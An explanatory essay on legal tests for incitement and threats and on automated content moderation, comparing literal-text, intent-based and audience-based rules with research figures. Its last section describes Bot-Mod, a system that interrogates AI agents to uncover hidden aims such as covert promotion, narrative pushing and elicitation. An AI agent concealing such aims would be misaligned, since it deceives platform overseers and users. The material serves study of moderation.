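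Holmes's test takes account of context that Hand left out. The same leaflet is more dangerous in a barracks than in a library. But the court upheld Schenck's conviction without showing that his leaflet had led a single draftee to resist. Field adds that Holmes never made clear what the danger was. It could have been one man refusing to serve, which was fairly likely but not very grave, or the collapse of the war effort, which was grave but very unlikely.

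Holmes proposed a stricter test for punishing speech later that year in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, another case about anti-war leaflets. He required either an immediate danger or an intent to bring one about, and he counted harm as intended only if it was the speaker's aim. He imagined a patriot who argues that the country is wasting money on aeroplanes, wins the argument and hinders the war as a result. Others might have foreseen that result, but the patriot did not want it. On the scale of mental states used for threats, Holmes required purpose, the highest level.

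### Sparks and time to answer

In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Benjamin Gitlow, the business manager of a socialist newspaper that printed 16,000 copies of a manifesto calling for Communist revolution. New York had made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. According to *Gitlow v. New York 268 U.S. 652 (1925)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, there was no evidence that the manifesto had any effect.

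In Gitlow v. New York, Justice Edward Sanford wrote that the state did not have to prove that Gitlow's manifesto was dangerous, because the legislature had already decided that this kind of speech was. "A single revolutionary spark may kindle a fire", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Lawyers call this the bad-tendency test, because it allows punishment for words that merely tend towards harm. The case also shows that a rule about words protects speakers only if the forbidden category is narrow. Holmes, dissenting, replied that "every idea is an incitement" and that this manifesto had no chance of starting a fire.

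Two years later, in *Whitney v. California*, the court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped found a Communist party in California. Justice Louis Brandeis, in a concurrence joined by Holmes, agreed with the result because Whitney had not argued at her trial that there was no clear and present danger. But he wrote that a danger was clear and present only if the harm was so close that it might happen before there was time for full discussion. If there was time, the remedy was "more speech, not enforced silence".

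Brandeis required the harm to be imminent because people can answer speech if they have time. Nobody has time to argue back when a man urges a crowd at the jail door to lynch a prisoner, but people can still answer a pamphlet a week later. Brandeis also required the harm to be serious. He doubted that a state could make it a felony to join a society that encouraged walkers to cross unfenced waste land, even if some trespassing was sure to follow.

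### The arithmetic of Dennis

In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Their appeal came before Hand, by then a senior appeals judge, who had to apply Holmes's test. The government had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution, according to vLex's *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*. Hand restated the test so that it no longer required such evidence. Courts should ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger. He upheld the convictions, and the Supreme Court affirmed them in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), where four of the six justices in the majority adopted his formula.

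Hand had used similar reasoning in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which he compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. Applied to speech, the rule is to suppress when

P × G > C

where P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and C is the cost of suppressing the speech. Suppose all harms can be measured in the same units and jailing a speaker costs 10 of them. Suppression is then justified whenever P is greater than 10 divided by G.

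| Feared harm | Gravity | Suppression justified if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 20 | 50% |
| Deadly riot | 1,000 | 1% |
| Overthrow of the government | 1,000,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

A speech with a one-in-three chance of starting a street fight is protected because its expected harm is about 7. The state may jail someone for a speech with only a 1 in 50,000 chance of bringing down the government, because its expected harm is 20.

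People reason this way when they insure a house against fire, and it isn't foolish. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who wrote for the four justices, had a fair point when he said that a government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". But insurers have records of thousands of fires, while no judge can tell a 1 in 50,000 chance of revolution from a 1 in 5 million chance. With the smaller figure, the expected harm falls to 0.2 and the speaker goes free. The verdict therefore depends on how frightened the judge is, as Hand himself complained in 1917.

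The benefit of suppression is also easy to overstate. If jailing the speaker reduces the chance of revolution only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, it prevents about 3 units of harm but does 10. Vinson did no such calculation. He pointed to the party's discipline, uprisings abroad and tense foreign relations, and he refused to make the probability of success the criterion, since even a doomed revolt would do great damage. The court retreated in 1957, when it held in *Yates v. United States* that prosecutors must show advocacy of specific illegal conduct and not just revolutionary doctrine, as Pressbooks' *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action* explains.

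### Brandenburg's three elements

The test American courts use today comes from a case about the Ku Klux Klan. Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally at a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Only the participants and the news crew heard him. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

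In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Brandenburg's conviction and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Courts usually divide this test into three elements, and the prosecution must prove all three.

- **Intent.** The speaker must want the listeners to break the law. Recklessness is not enough, although *Counterman* made it enough for threats.
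- **Imminence.** The speaker must be calling for lawbreaking now or very soon.
- **Likelihood.** These listeners, in this place, must be likely to do it.

A man who stands outside a shop with an angry crowd carrying petrol cans, and sincerely tells them to burn it down now, meets all three requirements of intent, imminence and likelihood. If he is an actor rehearsing a scene, he lacks the intent. If he tells the crowd to burn the shop down next year, the crime isn't imminent. If he is speaking to his bridge club instead of an angry crowd, the crime isn't likely.

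The court did not apply these elements to Brandenburg's speech. It reversed his conviction because neither the Ohio law nor the judge's instructions to the jury had distinguished advocacy from incitement. The speech would have been hard to treat as incitement anyway, because it was hedged with "might" and "if" and gave no time or target.

Field worked on *Brandenburg* as a clerk to Justice Abe Fortas, who drafted the opinion. She recalls that Fortas saw no real danger of violence at the farm and wanted to restore Holmes and Brandeis's test after decades of misuse. Some scholars trace the opinion to Hand's in *Masses*, but she says that neither she nor Fortas had it in mind. Fortas resigned before the decision came out, and Justice William Brennan's office removed the words "clear and present danger" from the draft. Justice William Douglas, who would have welcomed the change, wrote that the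 threats in cases where courts had applied that test were "often loud but always puny".

The seriousness of the feared crime decided *Dennis* but plays no part in the *Brandenburg* test, which Field regrets. Under that test, someone who urges capable followers to commit a massacre next month is not guilty of incitement, although prosecutors may be able to charge solicitation or conspiracy. Field wonders whether courts would keep to such a strict test in wartime. She thinks its strictness may still be useful, since judges are most tempted to overreact when the danger seems greatest.

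### Heated words in the street

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court applied *Brandenburg* to a remark made at an anti-war demonstration at Indiana University. After police had cleared the demonstrators from a street, Gregory Hess, standing by the kerb, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later," or possibly "again". A sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. The Court reversed his conviction because he was not addressing any particular person or group, and because "later" meant at worst some indefinite future time. The remark could even have been advice to calm down for now. Three justices dissented, arguing that the trial judge had heard the witnesses and was entitled to interpret the remark less charitably.

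*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the boycott case that the appeals court contrasted with the abortion posters, involved more violent language. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, were boycotting white merchants, and Charles Evers, a local leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told a crowd what would happen to anyone caught in "racist stores": "we're gonna break your damn neck." The merchants won more than a million dollars in damages in the state courts, but the Supreme Court threw out the award. It acknowledged that people might have taken the speech as an invitation to violence, but it considered the whole speech, mostly an appeal for unity, and what happened next. Some boycott-breakers had suffered violence in 1966, but nobody identified any violence after Evers's 1969 speech. If violence had followed, the court said, there would have been a substantial question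 whether he was liable.

A classifier that scored sentences by their literal content would rate Evers's as far more threatening than Brandenburg's. In *Hess*, a literal reading helps the speaker, because the word "later" was an important reason the Court reversed his conviction. But the justices also needed to know which way he was facing and what the crowd was doing.

### Tests that weigh the speaker and the audience

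Other countries punish a wider range of speech. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends to encourage it or is reckless about doing so. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorist acts in a way that suggests people should emulate them now, so British law separates praise from incitement less sharply than Hand did. The prosecution need not show that an attack was imminent or that anyone was encouraged.

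The main international test is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the UN human rights office adopted in Morocco in 2012. It interprets a treaty rule that requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The plan sets a high threshold for criminal punishment and lists six factors for courts to weigh:

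1. the social and political context;
2. the speaker's position and standing with the audience;
3. the speaker's intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough;
4. the content and form of the speech, including how direct and provocative it is;
5. its extent, such as how far it spread and how many people it reached;
6. the likelihood of harm, including imminence.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, also uses these factors. They are broader than the *Brandenburg* test because they cover incitement to hostility and discrimination as well as to crime. A court weighs the factors together, which helps when a popular preacher and an unknown teenager post the same sentence. But weighing them makes the outcome harder to predict, and Hand preferred a test of words because he thought judges would use such discretion badly.

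Susan Benesch, an American legal scholar who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, developed a framework for preventing violence between groups. She defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. An analyst using the framework considers the message, the speaker, the audience, the historical and social context, and the medium. Calling people cockroaches is an insult in many places, but it was far more dangerous in Rwanda before the 1994 genocide, when a popular radio station used the word for Tutsis.

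Benesch's definition of dangerous speech does not require intent, so it can include a false rumour of a coming attack spread by someone who believes it. Platforms can use her framework to decide where to send moderators, and community leaders can use it to decide which rumour to answer first. It is not a criminal test, and imprisoning someone for repeating a rumour they believed would be harsh.

### What a machine could observe

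Some elements of these tests are in the text, some depend on facts outside it, and others are predictions.

| Test | Mostly in the text | Needs outside facts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Masses* | Whether the words urge lawbreaking | Meaning of codes and allusions | None |
| *Dennis* | The harm advocated | The speaker's resources and the state of the world | Probability and gravity of the harm |
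| *Brandenburg* | A call to act, and any stated time | Intent, and whether listeners can act now | Likelihood |
| Rabat | Content and form | Context, speaker, intent, and reach so far | Further spread, and likelihood of harm |
| Dangerous speech | Message | Speaker, audience, context and medium | Whether the risk of violence rises |

A classifier can identify an instruction, a target and a time in "Burn down his shop tonight", but the words alone don't show whether they are a song lyric, a line quoted by a reporter or a message to forty people standing outside the shop. The platform may know facts that a court would struggle to establish, for instance that thirty people replied "on my way", but it usually won't know whether any of them has the means to start a fire.

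Intent and likelihood are hard to judge for different reasons. The speaker's intent is already a fact when the post appears, and later evidence, such as a private message explaining the plan, may reveal it. Likelihood depends on what other people will do, so more information can improve the estimate but can't make it certain. Removing a post also makes the estimate hard to check, because if no attack follows, the removal may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger. The Supreme Court judged Evers's speech thirteen years after he gave it, knowing that no violence had been traced to it. A moderator who saw a video of the speech that evening would have had to guess whether violence would follow.

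## The case for judging literal content

A moderator who judges a post only by its words doesn't have to guess whether violence will follow or what the speaker intended. Hand wanted judges to work this way because he distrusted their guesses in wartime. Platforms have the more ordinary reason that they make far more decisions than any court and have only seconds for each.

Suppose a platform published this rule: "We remove any text that says someone will or should physically injure a person. We leave up reports of violence that has already happened." The platform would remove "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" and "He needs to be tortured". It would leave up "Lock her up!", a news report of a shooting, and "I know which school your daughter goes to". Someone can accept that the rule wrongly removes the comment about the dishes and wrongly leaves up the one about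 the school, and still prefer it to the alternatives.

### What a published rule offers

Users can check a draft against a rule about literal content before they post it. If the platform judged intent or audience reading instead, they would have to predict what a stranger will conclude about their state of mind, or the reactions of many strangers. Justice Kagan worried that people who can't tell where the line is will hold back speech that is allowed. A strict but clear rule may silence fewer of them than a lenient but vague one.

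A literal rule also treats the same words alike whoever wrote them, so a senator gets no more latitude than a teenager. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, explain why large platforms already lean this way. Thousands of frontline reviewers must judge the same post the same way, so companies write their policies as "black and white codes" and mostly don't let reviewers use discretion. Specialists can carefully examine only a tiny fraction of cases. For most posts, then, the realistic alternative to a literal rule is a hurried guess about a stranger's intent rather than anything like a court's finding.

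Chakrabarti and colleagues also propose a test of whether a policy is clear enough. Readers apply the policy to the same posts without conferring, and their agreement must reach at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. To meet that standard, the team left out any criterion that required readers to infer an author's intentions or check whether a claim was true. In practice, they mostly compared the labels an AI tool produced from two differently worded versions of one policy, then reviewed the mismatches themselves. This is good evidence that the tool applied the policy consistently across wordings, but weaker evidence that people would agree on the labels.

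Appeals are simpler under a literal rule because the user and the company can look at the same two texts, the rule and the post. The user doesn't have to prove what she was thinking. Outsiders can also check the system. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech, missed hateful messages in coded language, and flagged replies that argued against hate. The researchers obtained these unflattering results without any company's help. To audit a system that also weighs each user's history, they would have needed thousands of convincing fake accounts or access to real people's files.

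Privacy is another argument for judging literal content. A platform that relies on users' histories and profiles has to collect them and let someone read them, usually because of a post that turns out to be harmless. A text-only system doesn't need those records. The CoPE model is also small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so a small forum can check its posts without sending them to another company. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that cheap, accurate filtering would also suit a government that wants to suppress political speech.

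### From keyword lists to written policies

The oldest text-only systems compare each word of a post with a list. If "kill" is on the list, they block both the message about the dishes and "kill the lights". Anyone can read the list and explain any result. But a keyword list does not judge literal content, because ordinary meaning depends on how words combine. A photographer who writes "I'll shoot you at noon, wear the red dress" has threatened nobody, and a reader can tell that from the sentence alone. A misspelling can also get a real threat past the list.

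A trained classifier such as ToxicBERT takes account of how words combine. It splits a comment into words and parts of words, represents each as a set of numbers that depend on the words around it, and calculates a score from those numbers. It learns how to calculate the score from labelled comments alone, without being given any rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier can therefore only approximate the policy behind the labels, from whatever the harmful examples have in common.

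A classifier trained on comments that people label toxic may learn to detect particular words rather than meaning. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%. Read literally, the sentence insults an essay. Comments labeled toxic often contain insults, and the classifier has learned to treat the word "stupid" as strong evidence of toxicity. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports the same weakness in a version that the company had trained to reduce bias.

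Perspective API is further from judging literal content because its labels include a prediction about how readers will react. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions let labellers call a comment toxic if it meets either half of that definition. The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that its published documentation omits.

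Perspective's history also weakens the argument from notice. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A website that relied on the scores could have started allowing comments it used to block, even though nobody there had changed a rule. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw stopped considering new users in February 2026 and is offering users no direct help in moving to a replacement when the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can keep studying the system.

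Newer systems come closer to applying a literal rule. A policy-reading model takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict on whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also returns its reasoning. A platform can change the rule by editing the policy instead of labelling thousands of new examples.

It is hard to get a model to follow the policy it is given rather than a general notion of harm. To address this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on deliberately contradictory examples, in which the same post appears several times with different policies and therefore sometimes with different labels. For example, a mild slight against a religious group violates a policy that bans every slight but complies with one that bans only violent threats. A model that judges the post without regard to the policy will get one of these cases wrong.

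In the team's own tests on hate speech, 89% of CoPE's flags were correct and it caught 93% of violations. It did worse on harassment, where 69% of its flags were correct and it caught 78% of violations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger general model, wrongly flagged nothing as harassment but caught only 17% of violations. All the texts and policies were in English.

When a policy contains a word like "credible", "veiled" or "joking", a model applying it has to infer facts outside the text it is judging, using that text and whatever it learned in training. A system that has only the text cannot apply Meta's rule on coded threats, which sometimes relies on local experts to say whether violence is imminent.

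Even when the policy refers only to the text, models apply it unreliably. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested 15 systems on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, with three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies contain rules that a reader can check one at a time. The next add exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest restate everything in invented terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The system has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. The best performer, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policies, 35.3% with the next and 12.9% with the hardest.

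The scoring is harsh because each policy has about 20 rules on average and missing one counts as failure. A system could often be right that a conversation broke the policy and still fail. But a user who appeals needs to know which rule she broke, and the company has to get that right too.

According to OpenAI, policy-reading models also take too much time and computing power to apply easily to everything on a platform. For some risks, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model will examine. In such a system, if the classifier gives the message about the daughter's school a low score, the policy-reading model never receives it and the written rule is never applied. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a policy-reading model.

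### The same sentence in seven systems

If text-only systems judged literal content, they ought to agree about the same sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested this on just over 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. Each hostile sentence begins with "all" or "some", names a group and adds one of more than 50 hateful phrases. Most then urge hostility, exclusion or harm, either weakly, strongly or with a specific instruction. Because every group appears with every phrase, any difference between groups comes from the group's name. The dataset also includes about 319,000 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones.

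The study tested the sentences on two dedicated moderation services (OpenAI's and Mistral's), four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective API. It reports their hate scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs.

| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
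| Hostile, all groups | 0.943 (Mistral's service) | 0.514 (Perspective) |
| Hostile, about "woke people" | 0.943 (Mistral's service) | 0.417 (OpenAI's service) |
| Hostile, about Christians | 0.970 (Mistral's service) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.957 (Mistral's service) | 0.000 (GPT-4o) |

Some of this disagreement is only a difference of scale. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds 0.629, while OpenAI's does so at about 0.40. The average hostile sentence about "woke people" exceeds both thresholds, although it only just exceeds OpenAI's, so both services would flag it even though their scores differ by half the scale.

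Differences in scale cannot explain the scores for positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. No sensible pair of thresholds would reconcile these scores. Claude and Mistral's service treated the slur as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while OpenAI's gave more weight to the praise. Both readings are literal, since the noun is ordinarily an insult and the predicate a compliment. The instruction to judge the words does not settle which should count.

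A written rule could settle the question, for instance by banning slurs in any sentence. But the researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to learn what each model treats as hateful by default. Their results show that systems don't necessarily agree just because they all judge text. They didn't test whether the systems would agree under one clear rule, and a literalist can fairly cite the study as a reason to publish one. The study also covers only hate speech, in English sentences built from templates. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers are now examining incitement and comparing the systems with American legal definitions.

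The differences within each system are harder for a literalist to explain. Averaged over all seven systems, hostile sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822, while the same phrases about interest groups, such as animal rights activists, scored 0.500. A company might defend this gap by saying that some groups need more protection, but then its rule should name those groups. The language models also used different score thresholds for different groups when making yes-or-no decisions.

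Chance also affects moderation decisions. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) measures the proportion of texts that receive conflicting verdicts from any two models of similar overall quality. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that such models can differ merely because of the random numbers used to start their training. Whether one of these texts is removed may therefore depend on which model the company happened to keep.

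### What datasets count as a threat

Anyone who trains or tests a threat detector has to define a threat, and researchers have done so differently. Bruni and colleagues describe an early definition that required an aggressor, a violent verb and a specific target, all in the text. Later definitions included threats implied through metaphor or hypothetical scenarios, and some also covered legal or symbolic harm. When the team applied a single definition to older datasets, the number of examples that still counted as threats varied enormously.

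| Original dataset and label | Texts with that label | Threats under the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| BRET-HD, "sexist threat" | 900 | 890 |
| Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, "threat" | 1,457 | 1,132 |
| Latent Hatred, "threatening" | 666 | 213 |
| BRET-HD, "non-sexist threat" | 1,193 | 93 |

The relabelling supports the literalists in one respect. The two people who did it followed shared written guidelines and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.91 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the definition they used isn't purely literal, because it covers statements "intended to announce harm", so they had to infer a purpose from the words.

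Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, found agreement harder to reach. They labelled 30,000 posts from Reddit, the microblogging site Parler and a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. A post counted as violent if it threatened or used physical force in a way likely to cause harm, including psychological harm. "I am going to kill you" counted even if the sender lived on the other side of the world. Chen and colleagues did not count "The United States should invade Canada and kill everyone", because an ordinary user has no army, but they say it could have counted if the president had posted it. That exception makes the label depend on the speaker, which a literal standard does not allow.

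Only 243 of the 30,000 posts (0.8%) were finally labelled violent. The three people who labelled each post disagreed about 676, nearly three times as many. They differed over jokes, implied threats, hypothetical scenarios and metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. Their agreement was 0.48 on a measure like the one Bruni's team used.

The proportion of threats also varies with the source and the definition. In an older collection of 28,643 sentences from comments on YouTube videos about contentious religious and political subjects, 1,387 (4.8%) threaten violence or express sympathy with it. ThreatCore is about 35% explicit threats and 23% implicit ones, because Bruni and colleagues assembled it from texts already labelled as threats or abuse and added machine-written examples. More than four fifths of its implicit threats are machine-written, so a detector's score on them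 may not predict how well it handles real ones.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one collection works on another. They used a simple method that counts the words in a post, ignores their order and learns which words are more common in violent posts. They gave it equal numbers of violent and non-violent texts, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
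|---|---|---|
| YouTube | YouTube | 82.2% |
| Their own | Their own | 73.6% |
| Their own | YouTube | 72.3% |
| YouTube | Their own | 68.0% |

Much of the vocabulary of violence evidently carries over between platforms and definitions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one rule for many sites. But testing on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts makes the detector look better than it would on the full collection. If it were 73.6% accurate on both kinds of post, it would catch about 180 of the 243 violent posts in that collection and wrongly flag about 7,900 harmless ones.

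More advanced systems have different weaknesses. On ThreatCore, with a threshold of 0.7, Perspective was almost always right when it flagged an explicit threat, but it caught only 22% of explicit threats and 0.5% of implicit ones, which would leave most threatened people unprotected. The most balanced language model in the basic test correctly labelled 77% of explicit threats and 78% of implicit ones, but it also labelled 34% of the harmless texts as threats, which would overwhelm its reviewers.

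### Figurative violence and veiled threats

Critics usually object that literal rules remove figurative violence, such as the flatmate's complaint, and miss veiled threats, such as the stranger's remark about the school. Chen and colleagues found that their detectors often missed euphemisms, coded language and historical allusions, such as a mention of guillotines.

Literalists reply that predictable errors are easier to correct than errors of individual judgment. If a company learns that its rule removes jokes about housework, it can draft an exception, run the new wording over thousands of old posts, see which decisions change and publish the result. When a moderator misjudges one speaker's mood, the company learns little about how to judge the next. This argument is good when applied to figurative violence, where mistakes tend to fall into recognisable types. But it depends on the company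 keeping the model fixed while the rule is in force, which Jigsaw did not do with Perspective.

But each exception makes the rule harder to apply. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 54.0% to 35.3% when the rules had exceptions and conditions. Some exceptions also reintroduce the judgments about intent and audience that the rule was meant to avoid. An exception for jokes, for example, requires someone to decide whether the speaker was joking or whether readers would take the statement as a joke.

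Veiled threats are a more serious problem because their wording is innocent. A platform that banned "I know which school your daughter goes to" would also delete ordinary conversation between parents. Publishing the rule even helps people who want to frighten others, since they can learn from it which menacing messages will stay up. Hand accepted that careful speakers would escape his test, and the platform's rule would likewise have left up the "GUILTY" poster about the thirteen doctors.

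## The case for judging speaker intent

A rule based on intent can distinguish a stranger who writes "I know which school your daughter goes to" from a parent who writes the same words, because only the stranger wants to frighten the reader.

People also use openly violent words for different purposes. Suppose four people post "I'll cut your throat". One is joking with a friend who has just beaten him at chess, one is quoting a novel, and one is a rapper performing a lyric. The fourth is a woman sharing a message from her ex-husband so that people know what he is like. A literal rule removes all four posts, although only the ex-husband meant to frighten anyone. Meta avoids some of these mistakes by exempting threats that people share to condemn them or raise awareness. According to guidelines quoted in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Instagram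 asks people to "express your intent clearly" when they share hate speech to challenge it.

Defenders of intent rules also appeal to fairness. Someone who stamps on your foot deserves more blame than someone who treads on it by accident, even though the accident still calls for an apology. In *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, an earlier version of the same survey, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024) argue that platforms can more easily justify acting against intentional harm, partly because requiring intent narrows what they may remove. They offer no evidence about what users think. The person harmed may see it differently, as Coles Whalen probably did when Billy Counterman said he had not meant to threaten her.

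### Intent in policies, datasets and detectors

Many platforms' rules already mention intent. In mid-2024, Twitter's policy described hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" supported hateful conduct. BandLab, a music-making platform, bans "expressing intent to cause specific harm" under *Incitement of Violence*. TikTok's definition of hate speech covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over a protected attribute. Wang and colleagues cite this definition as a rule about intent, but the words "or does" let TikTok remove attacks that nobody intended.

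Wang, Koneru and colleagues found that the research behind automated detectors mostly doesn't match such policies. The 17 taxonomies listed in their appendices sort abuse mainly by target, by type or by how explicit it is. They usually include intent only by implication, for instance when one separates abuse aimed at a person from general abuse.

They then examined 42 papers that introduced English datasets for training abuse detectors. Twenty mentioned intent, 15 gave annotators some context, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. The count of 20 is generous, because it includes any paper whose instructions or definitions mentioned intent anywhere. According to the table in the 2024 version, 12 of those 20 gave annotators neither the surrounding conversation nor any data about the account or post, so the annotators had to infer the speaker's intent mostly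 from an isolated message.

The detectors used even less. In 168 papers on detection, the team looked for ten kinds of information beyond standard text analysis, such as conversations, social networks and platform rules. The most common kind, data about users, appeared in 16 papers. Two papers used platform rules, and no paper combined more than six of the ten kinds. The survey ends in early 2024, so it misses most of the models that platforms can now use to apply a written policy. Those models can process an exception for jokes, but they still need evidence that the speaker was joking to apply it correctly.

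Wang and colleagues recommend giving annotators context and asking them about the speaker's intent, building detectors that can look up a user's past interactions, and combining software with user reports. They also want platforms to ask some people, before they post, what they are trying to do. They acknowledge that more context can make annotators disagree more and exposes more private information. They also note that groups can coordinate false reports against someone they dislike, and that platforms make money from quick and easy posting, which questions would slow down.

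### Author, poster and sharer

Wang and colleagues point out that the person who writes a hateful message, the person who posts it and the person who shares it may differ in whether they intend harm. An automated judgment of a post's intent therefore requires first choosing whose intent to assess.

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) describes a case where this mattered. In January 2022, an Instagram account that promotes British music posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a form of rap in which performers describe local violence in the first person and often exaggerate their own part in it. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review the track. Meta's specialists concluded that the lyrics alluded to a 2017 shooting and were a veiled threat. Meta removed the clip and 52 other posts containing the track, including the rapper's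 own. Its matching software later removed another 112.

Even if Chinx (OS) wanted to taunt his rivals, whoever posted the clip seems to have wanted only to publicise a song. Matching recordings with software doesn't show whether the poster is a fan, a rival or a critic. Meta could reply that a taunt reaches its target whoever posts it, but that argument concerns the audience, not the poster's intent. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence* admits that it can be hard to tell exaggerated lyrics from a genuine threat. The Board overturned the removal because Meta did not have enough evidence that the threat was credible.

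### Evidence a system could use

The evidence of intent that is easiest to obtain is in the text itself, where quotation marks, a laughing emoji or a hashtag can reveal what a writer is doing with violent words. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a system in which one model generates a defence of a post and another then judges the post. In one example, an initial prediction labelled a post as homophobic hate speech, although its writer was condemning a meme as "violence wrapped in hate speech". The defence cited that phrase, and the judging model's output also cited a hashtag supporting transgender rights. The same system classified "Crying inside weeds in the white roses again" as a racist metaphor, which matches the dataset's label, but a gardener might post the same words and mean them literally.

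Textual cues can cause both false positives and false negatives. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models that flagged acceptable texts for mentioning mildly sensitive words and passed hostile texts that contained no threatening phrases.

The surrounding conversation gives more evidence of intent. The message about the dishes is probably a mock threat if the two flatmates have exchanged them for years, but probably not if the sender's last three messages demanded money. One cyberbullying detector in the survey by Wang and colleagues compared the timelines of author and target and the accounts that both mentioned, which may indicate whether they know each other.

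An account's history can also help reveal intent. Someone who has sent the same menacing message to 20 strangers is unlikely to be joking with the next one. But researchers have also built detectors that use a person's location, follower counts or personality traits. These may correlate with abuse across thousands of accounts and still be weak evidence of why a person wrote a particular message.

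The remaining method is to ask the sender. A platform could respond to the message about the dishes with a short prompt: "Is this a joke, a quotation or something else?" The answer might be false, but having to give one would at least make the sender think, and a later message could contradict it.

### Questioning AI agents

Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, took asking further. They built Bot-Mod, a system that questions AI agents about their posts to uncover concealed aims. Its setting is modelled on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Bot-Mod chooses between five intents:

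- **organic contribution**, which means taking part with no hidden agenda;
- **subtle promotion** of a product or service;
- **narrative pushing**, or advancing a political agenda while sounding even-handed;
- **elicitation**, or getting others to reveal information or take some action;
- **spam**.

All but organic contribution count as malicious. None of them is a threat.

Bot-Mod first has a language model read the post and assign a probability to each intent. It then asks the agent up to three questions. One is an unexpected question about how the agent came to post, and another requests details that a moderator could check. The last confidently accuses the agent of serving some outside goal and invites it to correct the accusation. Police and intelligence interviewers use similar techniques.

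The unusual part is how Bot-Mod treats the answers. It doesn't ask whether an answer sounds innocent. Instead, it tells its language model to play an agent with each of the five goals in turn, and measures how likely the model would be to produce the answer that the real agent gave. It then subtracts how likely a typical answer to that question would be under the same goal, because some goals make any answer look more likely. For a choice between two intents, the update is

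new odds = old odds × e^(15.4 × d)

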